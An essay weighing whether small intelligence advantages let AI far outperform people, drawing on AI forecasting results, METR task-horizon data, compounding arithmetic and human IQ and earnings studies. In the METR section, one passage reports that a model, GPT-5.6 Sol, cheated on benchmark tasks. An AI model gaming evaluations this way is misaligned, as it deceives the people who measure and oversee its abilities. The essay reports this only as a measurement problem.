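Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not forecast meaningfully better than trained people. A critical essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, counts this among their predictions that events have falsified or soon will. That is premature on the results so far, because AI does not yet forecast meaningfully better than trained people. But parity doesn't confirm the prediction either, because an AI that will eventually far surpass people must first match them.

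A long tie between the bots and the Pros would not show that forecasting leaves little room for improvement, either. De Neufville notes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and to supplement their own analysis. If the Pros improve whenever the bots do, the gap between their scores could stay near zero while both become much more accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor would then be right that AI does not outperform people who use AI, but forecasting would still have had plenty of room for improvement. Premise 2 depends on how far both are from the best possible score.

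The evidence on that distance is thin. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses it, starting from a 2010 study that Daniel Reeves co-wrote. The study compared prediction markets with simple statistical models and found that the markets' errors were only 3 per cent smaller for American football games and 6 per cent smaller for film receipts. If a crowd with money at stake can barely improve on a simple model, most of the remaining error may be irreducible.

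Alexander objects that sport is a special case, because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched and games worth watching. Reeves and his co-authors had anticipated this objection. When they looked only at games between teams with winning records and teams with losing records, the markets' advantage was still small, with typical errors of about 13.0 points against 13.5 for the simple model. Alexander has better evidence from geopolitics that the limit found in football does not carry over to world events. Good forecasters improved on a constant guess of 50 per cent by 0.04 Brier points in the sports data, while the Pros improved on it by 0.13 on Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical.

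He then estimates how much further AI could go by assuming its advance over the best people will match some earlier advance. On his scale, the average person scores 0, professional superforecasters 35 and perfect foresight about 100.

- If AI gains as much as the 2010 markets gained over simple models, it reaches 56.
- If it gains as much as Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters, gained over ordinary superforecasters, it reaches 65.
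- If it gains as much as chess programs have gained over people, it reaches 85.

If the market gives an event a 50 per cent chance and the event then happens, these forecasters would on average have given it 54, 56 and 62 per cent. Alexander calls some of this napkin maths, and the method assumes the size of the gain it is meant to estimate. It is still useful for showing that even optimists about AI do not expect it to predict the future almost perfectly. Alexander, for example, thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that AI will go far beyond top people.

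There are better reasons to think that some room remains. Samotsvety's record shows that ordinary superforecasters were not at the limit. De Neufville adds that bots match skilled people despite faults that look easy to fix, such as failing to open web pages that people can read. Schwarz also expects considerable room for improvement, though he sells AI forecasts for a living and concedes that human superforecasters tend to disagree and regard their own work as close to optimal.

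Forecasters can be well calibrated and still have room to improve. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports on a study of about a million questions, in which crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened. But someone who answers 30 per cent to every question is perfectly calibrated if 30 per cent of the events happen, and a better forecaster could still work out which ones will. The study also found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas, though correcting a known bias takes little insight.

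### Why a small edge can pay

The most striking claims about AI forecasters in 2026 were about making money. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander reports meeting a start-up founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another founder said his company was beating the stock market by 25 per cent. Alexander believes them, but both founders were describing their own products.

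Even if the claims are true, they do not show that forecasting has much room above the human level. A trader profits by being more accurate than the current price, and the best human forecasters can often do that too. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and pays a dollar if an event happens, and the event's true chance is 54 per cent, the figure from Alexander's lowest estimate. A trader who knows this expects to make 4 cents on every 50, or 8 per cent before fees. The same knowledge improves the trader's expected Brier score only from 0.25 to 0.2484. A tiny gain in accuracy can therefore be very profitable, especially for someone who can repeat the bet.

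Speed helps an AI profit from mispriced markets. A person may need hours to find and study one, and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week. Its profits are still limited, because somebody has to take the other side of each bet. Alexander asked the first founder whether he could multiply his money by as much again. The founder said no, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest.

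Schwarz doubts that most of these profits come from forecasting. He says that AIs making money on the prediction market Polymarket mostly exploit price differences, react quickly to news, or earn small margins by standing ready to buy and sell. His own company bets on its forecasts, but he says its returns vary too much, over too few trades, to prove much.

Forecasts made without trading provide some evidence that market prices leave room for improvement. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI system, found that the system was less accurate than the consensus in busy prediction markets but still added information to it, because it made different mistakes. Good Judgment makes a similar claim for its human superforecasters. It says that before the US central bank's meeting in September 2025, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100 per cent while the market stayed in the low 90s.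 The bank did cut rates, but the superforecasters' advantage on that single question was less than 0.01 Brier points.

AI can also be useful in forecasting without being more accurate than people. Alexander paid $8 for an AI forecast that took five minutes, and he estimates that a human team would charge tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks. Someone who could never have afforded superforecasters gains a great deal from an AI that only matches their accuracy. This gain comes from lower cost and greater speed, so a limit on how accurate forecasts can be would not prevent it.

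### Mathematics

Mathematics has no irreducible error of the kind that limits forecasting. If a theorem has a proof, the axioms contain everything needed to find it, and neither chance nor missing data prevents anyone from doing so. When mathematicians fail for decades to settle a question that somebody later settles, they had the information they needed but had not worked out how to use it.

In 2026, AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which many able people had failed to settle over 87 years. The conjecture concerns when a mapping built from polynomials can be reversed. A counterexample to such a conjecture is hard to find but far easier to check, so their failure was one of search and left room for a better searcher. AI systems have since settled other problems that had resisted mathematicians for decades.

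These results came in a year when AI was still uneven. In June, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that the best model scored 6 out of 10 on First Proof, a set of ten previously unseen problems. Top mathematicians could do better. That score is already out of date, but it shows why an average can mislead. A system that does worse than experts on a typical set of problems may still solve one that no expert could.

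This is some evidence against premise 2, because a slightly better idea can be enough to settle an open conjecture. The proofs show that there was a lot of room above human performance. They do not show how much of it a thinker only a few per cent more intelligent could have used, because AI systems can also try many approaches at once and recall far more of the literature than any person.

De Neufville had doubted AI forecasters partly because language models seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge, and their success with open mathematical problems removed that doubt. The inference is sound about the models' ability to reason, but it does not show how much reasoning can achieve in forecasting, where even a perfect argument from incomplete data may support a probability of only 60 per cent.

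### A test for telling them apart

One can test whether a task has room for better thinking by holding the information fixed and adding more thinking, for example by giving the same team another week with the same documents or letting the same model reason for longer. If the results improve, the task had room for better thinking. If they don't, one can then keep the thinking fixed and add information. An improvement at that point suggests that missing data set the limit.

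A competent player of noughts and crosses gains nothing from another hour of thought, whereas more and better thinking about the same mathematical axioms keeps producing proofs. Forecasting improves with both longer reasoning and more information. For its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots, and in every pair the bot that reasoned for longer did better. With GPT-5.1, longer reasoning raised the average score against other bots from 4.56 to 11.3. On ForecastBench, Dominus found that showing models the market price raised their typical score from 51.5 to 68.1, on a scale where guessing 50 per cent every time earns 50.

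Neither result shows where the limit on forecasting accuracy lies, since most of these bots were weaker than the best people. A more useful experiment would give bots that already equal the Pros more time to reason about the same news. If they then clearly beat the Pros on new questions, that would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

If they did not, the prediction would gain only some support, because a failure to improve can mean either that the task has no room left or that more of the same kind of thinking doesn't help. Chess masters of the 1980s could have studied for another decade without discovering how much better than them a machine would one day play. To prove that a task has no room left, somebody has to calculate the best possible result. Schaeffer's team did this for draughts, but nobody knows how to do it for elections.

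## How small advantages add up over many moves, games and steps

The third premise is that slightly better results each time add up to only a slightly better result overall. A slight lead can grow in three ways, and the arithmetic is different for each. Two sides may compete repeatedly, with only the overall result counting. A task may consist of many steps that must all go right. Or the winner may put its gains into the next attempt.

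### Many games against the same opponent

Gwern uses the example of Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human chess player in history, and Komodo, probably the best chess program of 2016. Carlsen's peak rating was about 2,882 and Komodo's rating was 3,358, which gives Komodo an expected score of about 94 per cent in a single game. If Komodo wins each game with probability *p* and Carlsen wins the others, Komodo's chance of winning at least three games out of five is

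*p*^5 + 5*p*^4(1 − *p*) + 10*p*^3(1 − *p*)^2

With *p* = 0.94 this comes to 99.8 per cent, so Carlsen would win about one match in 500.

The calculation treats an expected score as a chance of winning, which is wrong when games can end in draws. A score of 94 per cent could mean 94 wins and 6 losses in a hundred games, or 88 wins and 12 draws. In the second case Carlsen would never win a match, and Komodo would fail to win only by drawing all five games, about once in 40,000 matches. So draws do not weaken Gwern's conclusion, but they matter more between closer opponents. AlphaZero's 57 per cent score against Stockfish came mostly from draws. With a 57 per cent chance of winning each game and no draws, AlphaZero would lose about 36 per cent of five-game matches. At its actual rates of wins, draws and losses, it would win 56 per cent, tie 43 per cent and lose fewer than 2 per cent.

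A bigger problem is that Komodo's lead is not slight. On the ratio scale for chess strength, 476 rating points make it about 15 times as strong as Carlsen. Without draws, a player who is only 5 per cent stronger than an opponent, and so scores 51.2 per cent on average, would win 52 per cent of five-game matches, 60 per cent of 101-game matches and 78 per cent of 1,001-game matches. For a small edge, the number of games needed to win 99 per cent of matches is roughly

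games needed = (2.33 / (2*p* − 1))^2

which is about 9,100 games here. Halving the edge quadruples the number.

Even after 9,100 games, the stronger player has typically won only 51.2 per cent of them. Repetition makes that player almost certain to be ahead, but it does not increase their share of the wins. Being ahead is enough when the whole prize goes to whoever leads at the end, as in a title match or an election, but it makes little difference when each contest has its own small prize. An airline that wins 51.2 per cent of the passengers it competes for will still have that share after a million passengers.

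Small advantages also add up within a single game, because every move is a chance to go wrong. To build AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, DeepMind first trained a network to guess the next moves of strong human players. It guessed right 57 per cent of the time, and DeepMind reported that small improvements in this accuracy made the program much stronger. Gwern cites this as a case where slightly better moves lead to almost certain victory. The example fits that claim only loosely, since guessing what a strong player will do is not the same as finding the best move. But it does show that a small gain in the share of moves guessed can lead to a large gain in the share of games won.

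### Steps that all have to succeed

Many tasks have no opponent but can still fail at any step. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of the others, and a single failure ruins the task, then *n* steps succeed with probability *p*^*n*. The number of steps a system can complete at a success rate *s* is its horizon length:

horizon length = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 99% of the time |
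|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | under 1 |
| 51% | 1.03 | under 1 |
| 90% | 6.6 | under 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.5 per cent doubles the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 138, because it halves the error rate and, when accuracy is high, the horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. A larger rise, from 50 to 51 per cent, barely changes the horizon because it removes only one error in fifty.

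This looks like a serious objection to premise 3, but its force depends on how one measures the lead. Suppose that the best people make a mistake in 1 per cent of steps and a machine makes 5 per cent fewer mistakes (an error rate of 0.95 per cent). Its horizon is then only about 5 per cent longer. On a task of 100 steps, the machine succeeds 38.5 per cent of the time and the people 36.6 per cent. The difference is never more than 2 percentage points, whatever the length of the task. The machine's relative advantage keeps growing with length, and at 1,000 steps it is 66 per cent more likely to succeed, but by then both almost always fail. Small advantages per step therefore add up to a large one mainly when the lead is bigger, for example when the machine makes half as many errors.

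Small leads grow faster when each stage often fails. Gwern describes a "leaky pipeline", in which the final output is the product of several factors. If a company's new products must pass ten stages, with a 60 per cent chance of surviving each, a rival with a 63 per cent chance is only 5 per cent better at each stage but brings 63 per cent more products to market. This is an exception to premise 3, although both companies still lose about 99 products in every 100.

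### Adding up numbers for thousands of steps

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the horizon formula to argue that AI progress can look slower than it is. Suppose the 50% horizon doubles at regular intervals. To go from one step to two, accuracy per step has to rise from 50 to 71 per cent, but to go from 64 steps to 128, it has to rise only from 98.9 to 99.5 per cent. Someone who tracked only accuracy per step would think progress had nearly stopped.

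The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that nobody corrects mistakes. In September 2025 the group tested language models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a dictionary that matched common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best one, which had 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), had less than a 50 per cent chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of about 95.5 per cent per step would have a 50 per cent chance of getting that far.

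Larger models lasted for many more turns than smaller ones, although most of the smaller ones were also nearly perfect at the first step, so a single-step test would have missed most of the difference. The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly for long stretches, but they had trouble when they had to do both and keep track of a total.

Their accuracy also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at that turn when the record had no errors, but they too got worse when it had some. This is probably because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has begun, so they tend to follow mistakes with more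 mistakes.

When earlier errors make later ones more likely, a small difference in early accuracy can grow faster than the formula predicts. But this effect disappeared in models trained to reason before answering. The Qwen3 models that reasoned first were equally accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. So this kind of compounding was a fault of certain models, and better training could remove it.

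The group then measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in one go while getting the right total at least 80 per cent of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432. If the steps were independent, GPT-5 made one mistake in about 9,800 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet one in about 1,900. Their accuracies per step would then be 99.99 and 99.95 per cent, a difference of only 0.04 percentage points, although GPT-5 made about a fifth as many errors per step.

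Both models are now more than a year old, and a spreadsheet can do the same sums without errors. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long tasks in the real world, where many actions are possible and several plans may work.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizons measure something similar on more realistic tasks, but use how long the tasks take humans instead of the number of steps. METR calculates them by fitting a curve that relates each model's chance of success to that time, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

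METR's early data showed the 50% time horizon doubling about every seven months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows about tenfold in a year.

The exact horizons are uncertain because few of the test tasks are long enough. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of 11.3 hours if METR counted its cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted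 it as success. METR considered neither figure robust. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer evidence, which includes much longer tasks.

The growth rate of the time horizons is better established than their lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Doing so never changed the doubling time by more than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

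The data poorly fit the explanation that this growth comes from small gains in accuracy compounding over many steps. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. If it had simply risked a slip at every step, it would have had about a 50% chance of succeeding at each task of about that length. METR now makes six attempts at each task, so GPT-5 would have succeeded every time at about 2 per cent of these tasks and failed every time at another 2 per cent. Instead, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed at another third. Tasks of the same length evidently differ a great deal in how hard they are for a model.

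*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that, in METR's data, tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. This is another departure from the simple chain, in which every minute of work carries the same risk of a mistake, so a model that succeeded at 90 per cent of 3-minute tasks would succeed at only 35 per cent of 30-minute ones. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

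Much of the growth in time horizons probably comes from models learning to do things they could not do before. That counts against premise 2, which denies that a little more intelligence turns failure into success across whole classes of problems, but it has little bearing on premise 3. It is also unclear how far the growth extends beyond tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, though the newest models came closer to the required standard than those of a year earlier.

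Ramez Naam argued in 2014 that each generation of AI would improve on the last by less. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimates of AI's 80 per cent horizon, the length of task it completes 80 per cent of the time. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a good reason not to treat METR's horizons as the length of job one can give an AI at work. But failures unrelated to length can greatly shorten an 80 per cent horizon. If one request in five fails because it is vague or a file is missing, the horizon is zero, however long the model can work on the other requests.

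### Mistakes that can be repaired

The chain formula also assumes that mistakes cannot be corrected. In a task of 1,000 steps, a worker who gets 99 per cent of steps right has about one chance in 23,000 of finishing without a mistake. A worker who gets 99.5 per cent right has one chance in 150, which is about 150 times better.

Now suppose somebody checks the work after every 20 steps, always notices a mistake, and has the worker redo those 20 steps. Both workers will finish, the less accurate one after about 1,220 steps on average and the more accurate one after about 1,110. Halving the errors, which made success 150 times more likely without checks, here saves about a tenth of the work. People facing a slightly more accurate machine could make up the difference by checking their own work more often.

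Checks of this kind are not always available. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, a model of how people work with AI, Liang (2026) distinguishes work that a machine can check, such as code with tests and mathematics with proofs, from work that a person has to judge, such as strategy and design. Some steps cannot be redone, such as launching a rocket or revealing a secret. Checks can also go wrong. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the running total at every turn, some of the reasoning models made new arithmetic errors while checking.

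Making each step more reliable also lengthens the chain. Liang borrows the phrase "march of nines" from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who observed that each additional nine of reliability, from 90 to 99 to 99.9 per cent, takes roughly the same engineering effort. Liang sees this as a reason people will have to keep supervising AI. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, a person who wants each unchecked stretch of work to succeed 80 per cent of the time must check every 22 steps, so a task twice as long needs twice as many checks.

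That is correct for a system that stays at 99 per cent, but raising its reliability to 99.9 per cent extends the stretch from 22 steps to 223. If each extra nine takes the same effort, as in Karpathy's rule, equal amounts of effort keep multiplying the stretch by ten, and the returns to effort do not diminish. A rival could also catch up easily, because a system that makes 5 per cent fewer errors is only about a forty-fifth of a nine ahead, and closing that gap would take about a forty-fifth of the effort needed for a full nine. The rule is an engineer's rough observation, though, and it must fail wherever the remaining errors come from missing information.

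### Winnings that go into the next bet

Reinvestment is the clearest case of a slight edge becoming a large advantage. Suppose a gambler has a 52 per cent chance of winning each of a series of even-money bets, and stakes a fraction *f* of the money at hand every time. A win multiplies the money by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. The average growth per bet, on a logarithmic scale, is

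growth = *p* ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*)

With *p* = 0.52 and *f* = 0.04, this is about 0.0008, so the money typically grows to 2.2 times its starting amount after 1,000 bets and 55 times after 5,000.

Luck still matters for a long time. The gambler has about a 26 per cent chance of being behind after 1,000 bets and about an 8 per cent chance after 5,000. The size of the edge matters even more, because growth depends on its square. With a 51 per cent chance of winning and a stake of 2 per cent, the money grows to only 2.7 times its starting amount in 5,000 bets.

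These stakes follow the Kelly criterion, a rule that maximises long-run growth by staking 2*p* − 1 of the money on each even-money bet. A slight edge compounds only for someone who knows roughly how large it is, because anyone who overestimates it will stake too much. At a 52 per cent chance of winning, a gambler who stakes 10 per cent each time typically loses more than 99 per cent of the money in 5,000 bets, even though the odds favour the gambler in every bet.

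How quickly a small advantage compounds depends on how often it can be used. Making 5,000 bets takes 250 days at 20 a day, but 96 years at one a week. Gwern remarks that an investing edge of 1 per cent a year is worth a billionaire's fortune, which is true for a large enough fund. The relative gain is slow, however. After 50 years, a fund that earns 8 per cent a year has only 59 per cent more than one that started with the same amount and earned 7 per cent. It would take about 75 years to become twice as large.

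The bets also have to be independent. A trader who places 1,000 bets on the result of one election has in effect made one bet. The stakes can grow only as long as somebody accepts the bets, as with the AI forecasters on Kalshi.

### Opponents who adapt

All these calculations keep the edge constant, but people who keep losing usually change what they do. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program far stronger than any human by rating. Researchers had earlier trained another program to look for weaknesses in KataGo by playing more than a million games against it. That program found that KataGo often failed to respond when an opponent was slowly surrounding a large group of its stones. Pelrine learned this tactic and used it without a computer's help during the games.

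Here repetition helped the weaker player, because each game gave it information about KataGo's play. A slightly more intelligent opponent would also learn from repeated contests, and might learn faster. But people who can study its past moves, copy its better ideas or decline the next contest have a good chance of shrinking its advantage before it compounds very far. They have much less chance if thousands of rounds pass before anyone notices they are losing, or if the first loss leaves them unable to play again.

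## What differences among humans and between species show

People differ in intelligence and compete all their lives for jobs, patents and public office. If small differences in intelligence build up into large differences in results, that should be visible in their careers. Both sides also compare species, because humans control the planet rather than other apes, which have smaller brains.

### Small differences and large outcomes

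Gwern argues that humans barely differ in absolute terms. Their reaction times are similar, they can repeat between three and seven digits backwards, and it is hard to tell bright people from dull ones using brain scans. Yet he thinks these tiny differences do much to determine who gets rich, who becomes a criminal and who does cutting-edge research.

The differences may be larger than they seem. A span of seven digits is more than twice a span of three, and digit span and reaction time are very simple tests. On a hard mathematics problem, one person may need an hour while another never solves it. Small physical differences between brains may therefore cause large differences in ability. If so, human careers are not examples of a slight lead in intelligence growing into a big one.

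A tiny difference in results can also produce a large difference in rewards. *Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, mentions a 2008 model by the economists Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier, in which the largest companies hire the most talented chief executives. The top executive in the model earns more than five times as much as the one ranked 250th, but if the 250th company hired the top executive, its value would rise by only about 0.016 per cent. The pay gap in the model is so large because even a tiny percentage improvement is worth a lot of money to a huge company.

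### Very gifted children

The best evidence that more intelligence keeps helping comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971 and follows more than 5,000 talented people. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* explains that most of them took the SAT, a university entrance test, at about age 12. The test is hard enough at that age to separate the top 1 per cent from the top 0.01 per cent. A typical member of the top 0.01 per cent is about 20 IQ points above a typical member of the top 1 per cent.

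Kell, Lubinski and Benbow (2013), in *Who Rises to the Top?*, followed 320 people in the top 0.01 per cent of ability until they were 38. According to a summary in *The talented 1 in 10,000*, 44 per cent of them earned doctorates (including degrees in law and medicine), compared with 22 per cent of the top 1 per cent and about 2 per cent of the US population. Makel (2016), in *When lightning strikes twice*, reports similar results for 259 equally gifted children whom Duke University identified. By age 40, 37 per cent had doctorates and 9 per cent held patents.

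Differences within the top 1 per cent also predict inventions and income. In the quarter with the highest scores, 13.2 per cent later held patents and 10.5 per cent had incomes in the top 5 per cent. In the lowest quarter, both figures were 4.8 per cent. Better qualifications do not fully explain the gap in inventions. Infoproc (2009) describes a study of 1,586 people from the top 1 per cent which found that, among people with similar degrees, those with higher scores still produced more patents and scientific publications. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* rejects the claim that ability stops mattering above some level.

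These results are evidence against a low ceiling on what intelligence can achieve, but they may overstate its effect. Children entered the talent searches because somebody encouraged them, and universities select students partly by tests much like the SAT. A slight lead in intelligence also has only a slight effect, since the share with doctorates rose from 22 to 44 per cent over 20 IQ points, or about one percentage point per IQ point.

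### A few scientists write most of the papers

Scientific output is far more unequal than test scores. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the papers of 6,891 authors listed in *Chemical Abstracts* and found that about 58 per cent had written only one. The number of authors with *n* papers fell roughly as 1/*n*², so for every hundred who wrote one paper, about one wrote ten.

As an explanation, the physicist William Shockley suggested in 1957 that publishing a paper depends on about eight factors, including finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result and persisting through revisions, and that these factors multiply. Someone 50 per cent better at all eight would then publish about 26 times as much. Gwern's leaky pipeline uses the same arithmetic. The gain from a slight lead is modest. A scientist who is 5 per cent better at all eight would publish 48 per cent more, and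 one who is 5 per cent better at only four would publish 22 per cent more.

Luck also contributes to unequal output. Roberta Sinatra and colleagues found in 2016 that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. In their model, a paper's citation count is the product of luck and a personal factor that is stable throughout a career. But that factor could reflect good contacts or a well-equipped laboratory as much as intelligence. Unequal output on its own therefore shows little about how much intelligence matters.

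A study of Finnish inventors, reported in Terviö's *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), found that about 7 per cent of men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test became inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of men who scored below the median.

### Chief executives and top earners

Sceptics point out that the most intelligent people do not rule. They argue that if better thinking were a great advantage in running a company or a country, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent in intelligence.

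Sweden has unusually good data on intelligence and careers because its military used to test nearly every man at about 18. Adams and colleagues linked the scores of 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom had run companies, to their later careers. The median head of a large company was in the top 17 per cent for cognitive ability, equivalent to an IQ of about 114. Psychologists also interviewed the men, looking for traits such as emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility, and their ratings predicted who would become a chief executive better than cognitive ability did.

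Even a good combination of traits was far from enough to make a man the head of a large company. When Adams and colleagues combined cognitive ability, the interview rating and height, the median head of a large company ranked in the top 5 per cent. But more than 100 times as many men in managerial jobs had a better combination than that and never ran a large company during the seven years of the study.

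Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,000 Swedish men. Average cognitive ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, an IQ of about 115. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them.

The plateau does not appear in neighbouring countries. Terviö analysed similar data on 336,000 Finnish men, with earnings from the same ages. The Finnish curve looks much like the Swedish one for the lower nine-tenths of earners, but gets steeper above that. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) quotes a later paper by Terviö and two colleagues, which found the same steepening among more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. The top 1 per cent of earners there scored about one standard deviation higher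 than median earners.

Terviö calls the difference from Sweden a mystery. He suggests that top earners in one country may report more of their income as capital gains, or that some future top earners in Sweden did not try hard on the test, but he has evidence for neither. Since the plateau appears in only one of the three countries, it is probably not a general rule. In all three, top earners are, on average, bright but not exceptional.

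The Swedish test also cannot show what happens at the very top of the range. *Cognitive Ability in Late Adolescence and Disability Pension in Middle Age*, which used scores from 1969–70, reports that the highest of the test's nine bands covered every IQ above about 126. Men with IQs of 130 and 160 would have received the same score.

### Why the most successful are rarely the most intelligent

More intelligence could help at every level even though leaders' scores are modest. When success depends on several traits, the most successful people will usually not be the most intelligent, because very high intelligence is rare and few of those who have it are also exceptionally charming, energetic and lucky.

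A simple model shows how strong this effect is. Suppose that success and intelligence both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.28. For someone whose intelligence is *z* standard deviations above average, the chance of reaching the top 0.1 per cent in success is

chance = Φ((0.28*z* − 3.09) / 0.96)

Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The top 0.1 per cent starts at 3.09, and 0.96 is the spread in success among equally intelligent people.

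| IQ | Chance of reaching the top 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 115 | 1 in 580 |
| 130 | 1 in 240 |
| 145 | 1 in 105 |
| 160 | 1 in 50 |

A person with an IQ of 160 is about 30 times as likely to reach the top as an average person. But people with IQs of 160 or more are so rare that they fill fewer than one in a thousand of the top places. The average IQ at the top is therefore only 114, about the same as among the heads of large Swedish companies.

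The Swedish data fit this explanation. Adams and colleagues found that 17 per cent of the heads of large companies came from the top 4 per cent of men in cognitive ability. Men in that group were therefore about five times as likely as other men to run a large company.

The model doesn't explain the Swedish plateau, however, because it predicts that average intelligence keeps rising with success. Something else must cause the plateau, such as rare strokes of luck that outweigh all other factors. If a few people of ordinary ability receive enormous salaries by chance, they lower the average score of top earners, even though ability still raises everyone's expected pay.

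Sorting people by ability and then looking at their earnings is more informative. Terviö did this for Finland and found that earnings rise with test scores across the whole range, and somewhat faster at the top. For Sweden, the review *Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations* describes two analyses in which the link between ability and earnings was fairly stable at all levels of ability. One found the largest gains among men with the lowest scores and similar gains across the rest of the range.

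A sceptic can accept all of this, since 49 out of 50 people with an IQ of 160 in the model still do not reach the top. Raising an IQ from 145 to 148 improves the chance of getting there only from 1 in 105 to about 1 in 90. Advantages other than talent matter too. In *Intergenerational top income mobility in Sweden*, Björklund, Roine and Waldenström (2010) found that in the top 0.1 per cent, when fathers' incomes were 10 per cent higher, their sons' incomes were at least 9 per cent higher. They considered the sons' IQ an unlikely explanation for this link.

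An AI might escape part of this limit, because a developer can try to train intelligence, charm and persistence into one system, whereas people have that combination only by chance. But training does not give an AI inherited wealth, a seat on a board or the loyalty of an army.

### Apes and people

People who expect large effects find their strongest evidence in human evolution. Yudkowsky notes that human brains are around four times the size of chimpanzees' and use about 20 per cent of the body's energy. He infers that the returns to thinking did not diminish sharply as our ancestors evolved. If they had, a more efficient brain would have shrunk to save energy, just as a household with enough light spends less when bulbs become more efficient. Brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have helped our ancestors survive and reproduce enough to justify the energy it used.

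Gwern notes that a house mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion. He thinks each added neuron brought a smaller gain in intelligence than the one before, and that humans are not that much smarter than other animals in absolute terms. Yet humans have reshaped the Earth and driven many species extinct. If he is right, a species can gain enormous power from added intelligence even when each extra neuron contributes less of it.

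However, having a brain four times as large is much more than a slight lead. Yudkowsky points out that some people already have brains 25 per cent larger than average, so a brain of that size does not automatically produce superintelligence. Neanderthals died out even though they may have had larger brains than modern humans.

*Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years but began farming only about 12,000 years ago. This timing supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that much of humanity's power came from knowledge and tools. Language, and later writing, let each generation build on what earlier ones had learned.

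People who lack the right knowledge can still do badly in the wild. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in a part of the Australian interior where the Yandruwandha people lived well. They had eaten large amounts of a local fern, probably without preparing it in the way that makes it safe. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared apes with children too young to have absorbed much culture. They gave the same tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. Others were social, such as following a pointing finger or learning a solution by watching somebody.

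| Group | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

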